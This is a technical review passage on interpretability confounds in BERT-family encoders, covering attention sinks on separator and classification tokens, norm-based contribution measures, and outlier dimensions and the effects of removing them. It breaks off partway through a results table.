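# Attention sinks, outlier dimensions and anisotropy as confounds in interpreting BERT-family encoders

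## How BERT processes text and how researchers interpret it

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a neural network that converts text into vectors, one for each word or word fragment, which other programs use to classify, search or label the text. A transformer is a stack of similar layers in which each position in a text gathers information from other positions through a mechanism called attention. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced this design for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. BERT is an encoder, which represents existing text, unlike decoders such as the GPT models, which write text from left to right. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) presented the model in *BERT*. RoBERTa, released a year later, has the same architecture but was trained on about ten times as much text. Both models are old by the field's standards but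 still heavily used. In *NeoBERT*, Le Breton, Fournier and colleagues (2025) counted more than 110 million combined downloads of the two from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

BERT's strong performance does not reveal how it works. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveys over 150 studies of what the model has learned and where it stores that knowledge. Many of these studies interpret BERT's attention weights or compare its vectors, and two regularities complicate such analyses. BERT directs much of its attention to the tokens that mark the boundaries of the input, and a few coordinates of its vectors are far larger than the rest. Judging how much either regularity misleads requires knowing what the model computes.

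### From a sentence pair to vectors

Take two short sentences that Devlin and colleagues use as an example: "the man went to the store" and "he bought a gallon of milk". A program called a tokenizer first cuts them into pieces from WordPiece, a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 words and word fragments. Common words stay whole. A rarer word such as "flightless" becomes two tokens, "flight" and "##less", where the hash marks show that the piece continues a word. The tokenizer then adds special tokens: [CLS], short for classification, at the start, and the separator [SEP] after each sentence. BERT receives fifteen tokens:

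[CLS] the man went to the store [SEP] he bought a gallon of milk [SEP]

("Sentence" is a loose word here. Either half can be any run of contiguous text, as long as the whole input stays within 512 tokens.)

Each token starts as the sum of three learned vectors of 768 numbers. The token embedding depends on the token's vocabulary piece, the segment embedding on whether the token belongs to the first or the second text, and the position embedding on its place in the sequence. The two occurrences of "the" therefore initially differ only in position, while the two [SEP] tokens differ in both position and segment. [CLS] always comes first and belongs to the first segment, so its starting vector is the same for every text, and it can get information about the man, the store or the milk only through attention.

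The fifteen vectors then pass through the layers. BERT-base, the version that most interpretation studies use, has 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer and about 110 million parameters. BERT-large has 24 layers, 16 heads per layer and vectors of 1,024 numbers. A token's hidden vector is the vector at its position after a given layer, which the literature on BERT often calls an embedding too. In BERT-base, this vector has the same 768 coordinates in every layer, so researchers can check whether coordinate 308, for example, behaves alike in layers 3 and 9.

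### What BERT trains on

BERT's main training task is to restore missing words. The training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, then replaces 80% of these with the symbol [MASK], replaces 10% with a random token, and leaves 10% unchanged. The model must predict each original token from the final hidden vector at that position. Some of the chosen tokens are left unmasked because [MASK] never occurs when people later use the model. Since BERT may have to predict even an intact token, the network has to maintain a context-dependent representation of every token.

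The original BERT also trains on next-sentence prediction. In half of the training pairs, the second text follows the first in the source document; in the other half, it is chosen at random. A small classifier uses the final [CLS] vector to predict which case applies. BERT reaches 97 to 98% accuracy on this task, but Devlin and colleagues warn that the [CLS] vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence until fine-tuning, the further training that adapts the model to a particular task. RoBERTa omits next-sentence prediction.

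*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) points out that every input contains the special tokens [CLS] and [SEP] and that training never masks them. The masked-word task therefore never requires a prediction at a [SEP] position, and it can shape the [SEP] vectors only through their effect on other tokens.

### Attention as a weighted sum

Every layer has two parts, or sublayers. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. In each head, three learned matrices turn the hidden vector at position $i$ into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, each of 64 numbers in BERT-base. The head compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ and computes

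$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l=1}^{n}\exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, $d_k = 64$ is the length of a key, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight from $i$ to $j$. The head's output $o_i$ is a weighted sum of value vectors. The layer joins the outputs of its twelve heads end to end, which gives 768 numbers again, and multiplies them by another learned matrix. The second sublayer, a feed-forward network, processes each position separately, expanding the vector to 3,072 numbers and compressing it back to 768.

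The softmax turns scores into weights, and its denominator makes the weights from each position sum to one. With fifteen tokens and equal scores, every token gets 1/15, or about 0.067. If one score is 4 higher than the other fourteen, that token gets 0.80. Raising or lowering all fifteen scores by the same amount leaves the weights unchanged, so a head cannot reduce its total weight when no token is a good match. The head can still contribute little, because its output from position $j$ is the product $\alpha_{ij} v_j$. A weight of 0.80 on a value vector close to zero adds almost nothing, which is easy to forget when looking at a plot of the weights.

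### LayerNorm and its place in BERT

BERT adds the output of each sublayer to the vector that went in, an arrangement called a residual connection, and then applies LayerNorm to the sum. In the formulation of *Layer Normalization* (2016), with the symbols that later work on BERT prefers, a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates becomes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} x_k, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}(x_k-\mu)^2 .$$

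The gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$ are learned vectors with one entry per coordinate, and $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. (Implementations also add a tiny constant to $\sigma^2$, to avoid dividing by zero.)

All 768 coordinates of a vector share one $\sigma$. If 767 of them have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and the last one equals 30, then $\sigma$ is about 1.47, and dividing by it shrinks the other 767 by roughly a third. Changing one coordinate before LayerNorm therefore changes every coordinate after it. The gain and bias do not depend on the input, so a coordinate with a very large bias tends to have a large value for every token, whatever the text.

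LayerNorm is easy to confuse with standardisation, a common correction in the literature on vector similarity. Both subtract a mean and divide by a spread, but LayerNorm computes these across the coordinates of a single vector, while standardisation computes them for each coordinate across many vectors from a corpus. A coordinate that is large for every token therefore stays larger than the others after LayerNorm but not after standardisation.

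Placement matters as much as the formula. BERT follows the original transformer and normalises after each addition, so that each sublayer computes

$$x \leftarrow \mathrm{LN}\big(x + \mathrm{Sublayer}(x)\big),$$

twice per layer and 24 times in BERT-base, on top of one LayerNorm after the input embeddings. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, call this post-LN. The alternative, pre-LN, computes $x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{Sublayer}(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ and adds one more LayerNorm at the very end. In a pre-LN model the sublayers work on normalised copies while the running sum travels upward untouched; *Peri-LN* (2025) describes its magnitude as exponential in depth, against mostly constant for post-LN. In BERT, every hidden vector that a researcher takes from the end of a layer has just come out of a LayerNorm, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ directly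 set the scale of its coordinates.

Newer models have mostly moved to pre-LN because it trains more stably. When Xiong and colleagues trained a post-LN translation model without warmup, the usual gradual increase of the learning rate at the start of training, it scored only 8.45 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, compared with about 34 with warmup. ModernBERT, introduced in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024), uses pre-LN and has no LayerNorm biases. NeoBERT and *m3BERT* (2026) go further and replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm, a variant that does not subtract the mean. Le Breton and colleagues write that all newer encoders use pre-LN, but they list one of them, NomicBERT, as post-LN in their comparison. Findings that depend on BERT's LayerNorm parameters need retesting in each pre-LN model.

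### Reading in both directions

BERT's attention formula does not restrict $j$, so every position can attend to every other position in either direction. [CLS], for example, can attend to all later tokens from the first layer on. This is what "bidirectional" means. It is also why BERT needs masking, since a network that sees both sides of a word could otherwise copy the word it is supposed to predict.

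GPT-style decoders use causal attention. They set the score to minus infinity wherever $j$ comes after $i$, which makes the weight zero after the softmax, so each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. The first token can therefore attend only to itself. If it is always the same token, its hidden vector at each layer is identical in every text and cannot carry any information about what follows. BERT has no causal mask, so the vectors of [CLS] and [SEP] may contain a good deal of information about the sentences around them. An argument that a decoder's first token receives attention but carries no information about the text therefore does not transfer to BERT without separate evidence.

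ModernBERT is bidirectional, but only every third layer uses global attention, in which each token attends to the whole input. In the other layers, each token attends only to a sliding window of 128 tokens. This makes no difference for the fifteen tokens about the milk, but in a long document, [CLS] attends to distant text only in the global layers.

### Four ways to interpret the model

Researchers who want to explain BERT's behaviour rely heavily on four practices, all of which work with the quantities above.

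An attention map is the grid of weights $\alpha_{ij}$ for one head and one input, and BERT-base produces 144 of them per input. Clark and colleagues treated the word that receives the most weight as a head's prediction of a grammatical relation. They found a head in layer 8 that links direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. Rogers and colleagues note that researchers dispute whether such weights explain the model's output, partly because later computations transform the heads' outputs.

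An attribution score estimates how much one input token contributed to an output, such as how much "gallon" contributed to the prediction of "milk". Researchers often start with the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as the token's embedding changes slightly. They reduce the gradient's 768 numbers for each token to a single score and rank the tokens by it.

Activation patching changes a model's activations instead of only observing them. *PatchLens* (2026) describes running the model on a source text and a slightly different target text, then rerunning the target with one activation copied from the source and checking how the prediction changes. With BERT, one could save the activations for "the man went to the store", change "store" to "garage", and see which saved activation, when copied in, shifts the prediction after "a gallon of" from "gas" back toward "milk". In *How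 to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) also count two cruder replacements as patching: zero ablation, which overwrites an activation with zeros, and mean ablation, which overwrites it with its average over a dataset. They consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside the network.

Similarity comparison asks how close two hidden vectors $u$ and $v$ are, usually by the cosine of the angle between them,

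$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_k u_k v_k}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Researchers use it to test whether a word keeps its meaning from one context to another, and search systems use it to match queries to documents. Since the numerator is a plain sum over coordinates, a coordinate with large values counts for more than one with small values, whether or not it has anything to do with meaning.

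### Confounds, artifacts and working parts

A confound is a property that affects a measurement but is not the property the measurement is meant to reveal. For example, a doctor who judges body fat by weight may overestimate the fat of a muscular rower, because muscle, the confound, also adds weight. The muscle is real and useful, so it should not be removed just to make the reading more accurate. If the scale shows two kilograms with nobody on it, however, the error is in the instrument, and resetting the scale fixes it.

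Both kinds of error occur in the study of BERT. Clark and colleagues had to convert attention between tokens into attention between words, and when the tokenizer had split a word, they added up the weights on its pieces. Under perfectly even attention, "flightless" would then receive twice the weight of "birds" because it consists of two tokens. This is a measurement artifact, and a different way of counting removes it without changing the model. The large coordinates can also mislead a measurement, but the model depends on them. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) found that they distort the space of BERT's vectors and that the model's predictions deteriorate badly without them.

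Whether a correction is sensible depends partly on whether it changes the analysis or the model. Leaving a large coordinate out of a cosine is harmless if the question is about the other 767, but deleting it inside the network changes the model under study. A correction to the analysis alone can also remove too much. Many studies drop [CLS] and [SEP] from attention maps and analyse only the weights between words. Rogers and colleagues object that this is unwarranted if attention to special tokens matters when the model makes its predictions. [CLS] might hold part of the sentence structure that such studies look for between words. An attention map alone is not enough to determine whether it does; researchers also have to change the model's computation at those tokens and check whether its predictions change.

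## Attention sinks on separator, classification and punctuation tokens

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of the attention weight from most positions in a text, regardless of its relevance to them. It appears as a vertical stripe on an attention map because most rows have much of their weight in the same column. BERT's sinks are [SEP], [CLS] and, in some layers, the period and the comma. The best-known explanation, the no-op hypothesis, is that a head attends to these tokens when its function does not apply, so that it adds little to the representation ("no-op" is a programming term for an instruction that does nothing). The evidence for this hypothesis is good but more indirect than later researchers tend to assume.

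### How much attention the sinks receive

Clark and colleagues ran BERT-base on 1,000 unmasked Wikipedia segments, each with two consecutive paragraphs and at most 128 tokens. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to [SEP]. Since [SEP] occurs twice in each segment, even attention would give it about 2/128 of the total, less than a thirtieth of the observed share.

Heads in early layers attend most to [CLS], those in middle layers to [SEP], and those in deep layers to periods and commas. The uncased version of BERT has a similar pattern, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Clark and colleagues suggest that heads may attend to [CLS] and [SEP] because these tokens are always available, while periods and commas are the most common tokens in the data apart from "the".

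Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) found in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* that the vertical stripes in BERT's attention maps belonged almost exclusively to [CLS] and [SEP]. They fine-tuned BERT on seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and measured attention to nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects and negation words, expecting some of the stripes to fall on linguistically important words. A few heads attended more to nouns, direct objects or negation than before fine-tuning, but those weights were negligible compared with the ones on special tokens.

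Kovaleva and colleagues also estimated how common the stripes are. They sorted about 400 attention maps by hand into five types: vertical stripes, diagonals (attention to the previous or next token), a mix of the two, blocks (attention within one sentence of a pair), and a heterogeneous remainder. They trained an image classifier on these labels and ran it on up to 1,000 examples per task. The share of heterogeneous maps ranged from 32% on the paraphrase task MRPC to 61% on a task with pairs of questions from Quora. They treat this share as an upper limit on the proportion of heads that could capture structure beyond adjacency and separators. The other four types together made up about two thirds of the maps on MRPC.

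Such percentages depend heavily on how heads are classified. Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, divide a head's average attention weight per special token by its average weight per token of any kind. They call the head a delimiter head if the mean of this ratio over 1,000 inputs is significantly above 3. About 73% of heads pass this test, averaged over four fine-tuned models. The threshold is low. In a 128-token input with three special tokens, a ratio of 3 requires only 9/128 of the weight, or 7%. Many delimiter heads also pass the test for attention to neighbouring or syntactically related words. Pande and colleagues warn that plain averages can mislead, because for some heads the ratio varies so much between inputs that a few extreme cases inflate the mean.

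Researchers who study large decoders sometimes use a much higher threshold. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) mentions 1,000 times the average attention per token. No token in BERT can reach that, because the input has at most 512 tokens, and even a token that received all the attention from every position would have only 512 times the average. The survey also requires a sink to contribute little despite the high attention it receives, and treats this mismatch as the essential property. For BERT it is better to define sinks by attention alone, because researchers disagree about whether [SEP] contributes little.

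### The argument for a no-op

Clark and colleagues find that attention heads at a [SEP] position give more than 90% of their weight to that [SEP] and the other [SEP]. This counts against a rival to their no-op hypothesis, in which [SEP] collects information about its segment for other heads to read. If the rival were right, the heads at [SEP] should attend broadly over the segment.

Head 8-10 (layer 8, head 10) links direct objects to their verbs. In "he bought a gallon of milk", it should connect "gallon" to "bought". The words "a" and "of" have no such link, but their attention weights must still sum to one. Clark and colleagues report, from a qualitative look at example maps, that words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP] in this head. At this point they only speculate that attending to [SEP] serves as a no-op when the head's function doesn't apply.

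They then tried to test it with gradients, computing how fast BERT's error on the masked-word task changes as each attention weight changes. From layer 5 on, where attention to [SEP] also becomes high, the gradients for [SEP] become very small. They conclude that attending more or less to [SEP] does not substantially change BERT's outputs.

That conclusion goes further than a gradient can. Write $L$ for the error and $g_i$ for its gradient with respect to the head's output $o_i$ at position $i$. Because $o_i$ is the weighted sum of the value vectors $v_j$,

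$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = g_i \cdot v_j .$$

This derivative is small if $v_j$ is short, as the no-op hypothesis requires, but also if the head's output at position $i$ has little effect on the error or if $v_j$ is orthogonal to $g_i$. The derivative also holds all the other weights fixed, whereas under the softmax any weight that leaves [SEP] has to go to other tokens. And it describes a tiny change, while removing a sink may shift more than half of a head's weight at once. A head could therefore depend heavily on having [SEP] available even if the gradient for its weight on [SEP] is close to zero.

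Clark and colleagues computed gradients of the error on the masked-word task, so their results do not cover next-sentence prediction or any fine-tuned task, where the boundary between two texts may be more important. Kovaleva and colleagues assume that attention to special tokens matters for reasoning across sentences, but they do not test this either.

### From weights to contributions

If the value vector of [SEP] is short, one can measure that directly. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrite the output of a head so that each token's share in it becomes visible:

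$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O .$$

Here $x_j$ is the hidden row vector of token $j$ as it enters the layer, $W^V$ and $b^V$ turn it into a value vector, and $W^O$ is the head's part of the output projection matrix. The token's contribution to position $i$ is the vector $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, and Kobayashi and colleagues measure its size by its norm, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\rVert$.

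Suppose that a head at the position of "milk" attends to three tokens, with these invented numbers:

| Token | Weight | Norm of $f(x_j)$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| gallon | 0.15 | 4 | 0.60 |
| bought | 0.05 | 4 | 0.20 |

An attention map would show [SEP] more than five times as dark as "gallon", although "gallon" contributes 1.5 times as much. If [SEP] were removed and the softmax redistributed its weight proportionally, "gallon" would get 0.75 and "bought" 0.25, and their contributions would rise to 3 and 1. [SEP] therefore contributes little itself but reduces the other two contributions to a fifth of those values, an effect the gradient misses.

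Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT-base with 992 of the Wikipedia sequences from Clark and colleagues. As in earlier work, the attention weights were large for [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation. Measured by the norms, however, these tokens generally contributed little. For [SEP], the rank correlation between the weight and the norm of $f(x)$ was −0.69, so the transformed vector tends to be short where the weight is high. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for periods and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens. These figures pool all heads, layers and pairs of positions, so they mostly describe differences between heads. Heads that attend heavily to [SEP] usually also shrink its vector.

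The shrinking happens mainly in the transformation $f$. Hidden vectors arrive from LayerNorm with fairly similar lengths; their standard deviation averages 12% of the mean, compared with 22% after the transformation. Common words in general have shorter transformed vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least frequent in a reconstruction of BERT's training data, and this rank correlated at 0.75 with the norm but only at 0.06 with the attention weight. Without special tokens, periods and commas, the correlation with the norm was still 0.69. The low norm of [SEP] may therefore be partly an instance of something BERT does with frequent, uninformative words of every kind. (Outlier dimensions may also help to produce the sinks.)

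These results fill the main gap in the case for the no-op hypothesis by showing that heavy attention to [SEP] usually does go with a small contribution. They also weaken one of its premises, because the finding that [SEP] gives 90% of its weight to the [SEP] tokens doesn't measure how much those tokens contribute. With the norms from the example, that 90% would contribute 0.45 and the 10% on ordinary words would contribute 0.40. The attention maps therefore leave open that [SEP] could still gather some segment information. Ruling this out would require the norms for the rows that start at [SEP], but the published comparison averages over all rows.

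To test whether norms are a better measure than attention weights, Kobayashi and colleagues used a translation model's attention to match German words to their English translations, a task with known answers. With the best layer for each measure, the error rate was 29.8% for weights and 25.0% for norms, averaged over five training runs. The weights often matched words to the end-of-sentence token, and the norms corrected for that. An earlier correction, effective attention, removes only the parts of the weights that cannot affect the output. Short inputs have no such parts, so it leaves the attention map of a fifteen-token sentence unchanged.

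The norm, however, ignores direction. In the example, the three contributions sum to 1.2, but the output has that length only if all three vectors point the same way. If the vectors for "gallon" and "bought" point in opposite directions, their sum has length 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, the same length as the [SEP] vector. Contributions from different heads can also cancel, so for a whole layer Kobayashi and colleagues add up each token's vectors across heads before taking the norm. Their measure covers only attention, leaving out the residual connection and LayerNorm, which later methods for decomposing a whole layer include.

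A short vector may still be useful if it always points the same way, since later layers could use it as a marker. *Attention Sinks* (2025) describes a hand-built two-layer transformer in which a sink marks tokens, though with a large vector. In the first layer, every token after a [SEP] attends only to that [SEP] and receives a tag from its value vector. The second layer uses the tags to determine which tokens to average. On an attention map, the first layer would look just like a no-op. The construction is not evidence about BERT, but it shows that a stripe of attention on [SEP] can come from a sink that is essential to the model's computation.

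### Models trained on source code

A BERT model trained on code seems not to have developed a no-op, although BERT should develop one on any training data if it needs one. In *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT*, Sharma and Fard (2022) trained BERT-base from scratch on about 165,000 samples of Java code, without the comments. The average attention to [CLS] and [SEP] ranged from 0 to 0.10 across heads, compared with 0 to 0.6 for English. Identifiers (the names of variables, methods and classes) received 30 to 45% of the attention in most layers, and separators such as semicolons and braces received the most in the last layer.

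Some of the contrast comes from how attention is counted. Sharma and Fard divide the attention to a special token by its number of occurrences. The figures for identifiers cannot be per-occurrence averages, because four identifiers at 30% each would exceed 100%. So they appear to compare a single [SEP] with all identifiers together. Counting per occurrence would also halve the English figure for [SEP], which occurs twice per segment, to 0.3. That is still three times 0.10, so a real difference from English probably remains. Even so, 0.10 is about 13 times an even share for one token in a 128-token input.

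*Naturalness of Attention* (Saad and Sharma, 2023; a different Sharma) reports the opposite result for CodeBERT, a model with RoBERTa's architecture trained on code in six programming languages paired with English text. On 5,000 snippets each of Java and Python, CodeBERT's counterparts of [CLS] and [SEP] received more attention on average than any other type of token. The [CLS] counterpart received the most in layers 2 to 4. In layers 5 to 7, its attention dropped and the [SEP] counterpart's peaked. When Saad and Sharma used the norms of Kobayashi and colleagues instead, both tokens ranked below identifiers and special symbols. The same pattern appears in English, and Saad and Sharma explain it the same way, suggesting that a head attends to these tokens when no other tokens are relevant.

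They average the attention weights over the pieces of a split word, whereas Clark and colleagues add them up. This lowers the totals for long identifiers and so slightly favours the special tokens. But the two studies also differ in architecture, training data and the presence of English text, and nobody has varied these one at a time. Measuring vector norms in the Java model would help most. Its semicolons and braces might be sinks with short vectors, much like periods and commas in English, although the relatively large contribution of special symbols in CodeBERT is evidence against that guess.

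Sharma and Fard also conclude from the low attention to [CLS] that its vector cannot efficiently capture the code sequence. This confuses attention *to* [CLS], which determines how much other positions take from it, with attention *from* [CLS], which affects what [CLS] itself contains. They did find that identifier vectors beat the [CLS] vector at detecting duplicate code, but the same was true in CodeBERT, where using identifier vectors raised the F1 score from 0.63 to 0.76. CodeBERT's counterpart to [CLS] gets plenty of attention, so low attention cannot be the general reason these vectors perform poorly.

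### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning changes BERT's attention sinks. Kovaleva and colleagues found that it changed attention maps most in the last two layers on all but one task. Pande and colleagues found that attention to special tokens fell in the last four layers, mainly because of a drop in attention to [SEP], while attention to [CLS] changed little. Attention to tokens within the same sentence rose. They take this as support for the no-op hypothesis: as the final layers specialise for the task, their heads perform no-ops less often and so attend less to [SEP].

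A more mundane explanation also fits. Classification tasks use only the final [CLS] vector, so attention from any other position in layer 12 has no effect on the prediction. A change in that attention may be a by-product of changes that matter for [CLS]. Averaging over all rows of the attention map mixes attention from [CLS] with attention from the other positions. Pande and colleagues also suggest that the first layer has so few delimiter heads because [CLS] and [SEP] only start to accumulate information from the sequence after that layer, which fits poorly with the idea that attention to these tokens is purely a no-op.

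Kovaleva and colleagues also disabled attention heads, though not to test sinks, by giving every token the same weight, $1/n$ for an input of $n$ tokens. A disabled head can't act as a no-op, because it adds the average of all value vectors at every position. Disabling single heads often improved the results, by up to 1.2 percentage points on MRPC, and disabling the entire first layer improved the results on a small inference task by 3.2 points. On two other tasks, disabling a layer lowered the results by up to 0.2 points. Fine-tuned BERT can evidently do without the no-op in one head at a time. However, the intervention also removes everything else the head does, so the effects of removing a harmful pattern and a useful sink could offset each other.

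### A sink token added on purpose

A cleaner experiment would give a model a token that can only absorb attention. Such an experiment exists for diffusion language models, which are close relatives of BERT. Like BERT, they are bidirectional transformers that learn to fill in masked words, but they also generate text by starting with a sequence of [MASK] tokens and replacing them with words over many steps.

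*Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (Rulli, Petruzzi et al., 2025) examined three diffusion language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and found sinks in all of them. In LLaDA, which was trained from scratch, the sinks form on punctuation, whitespace and end-of-text tokens, and often move as the model fills in the text. In Dream, which started from a decoder's weights, the sink often begins at the rightmost masked token and shifts to the left. Sinks therefore require neither causal attention nor a fixed first token. When Rulli and colleagues masked out the sinks, performance declined only slightly, whereas decoders tend to break down under the same treatment.

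In *One Token Is Enough*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured the value vectors of these moving sinks. Their average norm was 2.36 in LLaDA, compared with 7.60 for other tokens, and 3.15 in Dream, compared with 7.79. They then trained diffusion models with one extra token. Every other token can attend to it, but it attends only to itself, so it cannot take in information from the text. In one version, they also set its value vector to zero in every layer.

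The table gives the scores of a model with 0.5 billion parameters on multiple-choice tests of science knowledge (ARC), reading comprehension (RACE) and everyday reasoning (HellaSwag and PIQA):

| Test | No extra token | Learned value vector | Zero value vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, easy | 44.70 | 55.47 | 55.68 |
| ARC, challenge | 27.13 | 32.17 | 32.94 |
| RACE | 31.29 | 33.79 | 32.87 |
| HellaSwag | 35.21 | 48.91 | 48.81 |
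| PIQA | 55.28 | 63.44 | 64.09 |

The zero version did as well as the learned one, so the benefit cannot come from the value vector. Moving the token from the start of the sequence to the end made little difference, and adding two or four tokens was no better than adding one. These results are the most direct evidence that a bidirectional model can benefit from a pure no-op.

The gains are less uniform than they appear in the table. The same model's score on a test of social reasoning fell from 40.28 to 37.82. At 1.5 billion parameters, the improvement on HellaSwag was less than two points, and two of eight scores fell slightly. These models also started from the weights of Qwen2.5, a decoder, and may well have inherited attention sinks from it. A model that Zhang and colleagues trained from scratch is therefore stronger evidence. Its HellaSwag score rose from 31.56 to 40.43, although its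 score on the harder ARC questions fell by almost three points.

When a sink is masked, a diffusion model may shift its attention to another token with a short value vector, which could explain why masking the sinks does little harm even though adding one helps so much. This would also explain why BERT uses periods and commas as sinks alongside its special tokens, but it remains a conjecture.

BERT's [CLS] and [SEP] tokens are always available as attention sinks, but unlike the added token, they can attend to the words around them. In the last layer, [CLS] attends very broadly. Clark and colleagues measured an average entropy of 3.89 nats for its attention, the same as if it spread its weight evenly over 49 tokens, and they connect this breadth with next-sentence prediction. A token can thus absorb surplus attention in the early layers and still hold information about the text by the last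 layer.

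## Outlier dimensions: definitions, effects of removal and origins

BERT has outlier dimensions, a few coordinates of its hidden vectors that have unusually large values or unusual LayerNorm parameters at the same index across layers. The best known are coordinates 308 and 381 (counting from zero) of BERT-base-uncased. Setting both to zero throughout the network ruins the model's predictions, while doing the same to two random coordinates has almost no effect. Researchers still disagree about which coordinates count as outliers, how much BERT relies on them and why training produces them.

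### Competing definitions

*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva et al.) defines outlier dimensions using the gains and biases of the LayerNorm at the end of each layer. A dimension is an outlier if, in at least half of the layers, its gain and its bias are both at least 3 standard deviations from their respective means over the layer's 768 dimensions. In BERT-base-uncased, the outliers are dimensions 308 and 381. According to the parameter values in the paper's appendix, 308 meets the threshold in eight of the twelve layers and 381 in seven.

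A parameter can be an outlier because it is unusually small. Coordinate 381 has an unusually small gain in every layer. In layer 11 its gain is 0.185, compared with an average of 0.817, while its bias is 1.234, the largest of all 768. Coordinate 308 has a below-average gain in layers 1 to 7 and by far the largest gain in layers 8 to 11. The rule treats a small gain with a large bias the same as a large gain, although the first pushes a coordinate toward the same value for every token and the second amplifies differences between tokens.

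The thresholds also vary from model to model, so the rule is more of a search procedure than a definition. For BERT-large, Kovaleva and colleagues require extreme parameters in only a third of the layers, and for RoBERTa they lower the cut-off to 2 standard deviations.

Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, examined vectors rather than parameters. They ran BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on movie reviews and Quora questions, collected over 3.5 million token vectors from each model, and checked which coordinates had the lowest and highest values in each vector. In BERT-base, coordinate 557 was the lowest in 96.60% of the vectors. In RoBERTa-base, coordinate 588 was the highest in every vector, and coordinate 77 was the lowest in 88.19%.

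Luo and colleagues report an outlier at coordinate 557 in BERT-base, rather than at 308 or 381. The most likely reason is that they used different trained weights, such as the cased version; they identify their model only as BERT-base. Kovaleva and colleagues found that even the Google and Hugging Face copies of the same BERT-base configuration have outliers at different indices and with opposite signs. For RoBERTa-base, both methods pick 77 and 588, so they agree better than the BERT indices suggest.

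Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, add a condition to the parameter rule. Removing the coordinate must also reduce accuracy on MNLI at least five times as much as removing a random coordinate does. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They find the same pairs, 308 and 381 in BERT and 77 and 588 in RoBERTa. But this condition makes it true by definition that outlier dimensions matter to the model. The factor of five is also hard to apply, because removing one random coordinate left accuracy unchanged at 84.5%, so any drop at all would meet the threshold.

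Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, count a coordinate as an outlier if its variance across sentences is at least five times the average. They credit this definition to the two studies of LayerNorm parameters, although neither study measures variance. Under this definition, a coordinate that equals 10 in every sentence is not an outlier because it has no variance, but Luo and colleagues would consider it an extreme case.

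| Criterion | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme gain and bias in many layers | 308, 381 | 77, 588 |
| Lowest or highest value in most vectors | 557 | 77, 588 |
| Extreme parameters and damage on removal | 308, 381 | 77, 588 |
| Variance at least 5 times the average | 2 before fine-tuning, 62 after | 4 before, 64 after |

### Removing the outliers from every layer

To remove a coordinate, Kovaleva and colleagues set its gain and bias to zero in the final LayerNorm of every layer, which makes the coordinate zero in every layer's output. For two coordinates in BERT-base, this changes 48 of 110 million parameters. They then measured the model's loss on masked words from Wikipedia articles. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen coordinates and averaged the loss over 1,000 draws.

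| Model | Intact | Random coordinates removed | All outliers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| BERT-medium | 2.00 | 2.04 | 3.21 |
| BERT-base | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

Losses of 2.30, 4.53 and 7.85 are equivalent to a uniform guess among 10, 93 and roughly 2,600 words, respectively. In one example, RoBERTa filled in missing words in a passage praising the film *Ghostbusters* for its blend of comedy, action and horror. It correctly filled in "action" both when intact and when two random coordinates were removed, but filled in "dinner" when its outliers were removed.

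Kovaleva and colleagues also removed the outliers from BERT-base after fine-tuning it on tasks from GLUE. The table shows the change in score for MNLI, STS-B (rating how similar two sentences are), CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) and SST-2 (judging whether a movie review is positive). The full model scored 84.1 on MNLI, 88.8 on STS-B, 56.8 on CoLA and 92.5 on SST-2.

| Coordinates removed | MNLI | STS-B | CoLA | SST-2 |
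|---|---|---|---|---|
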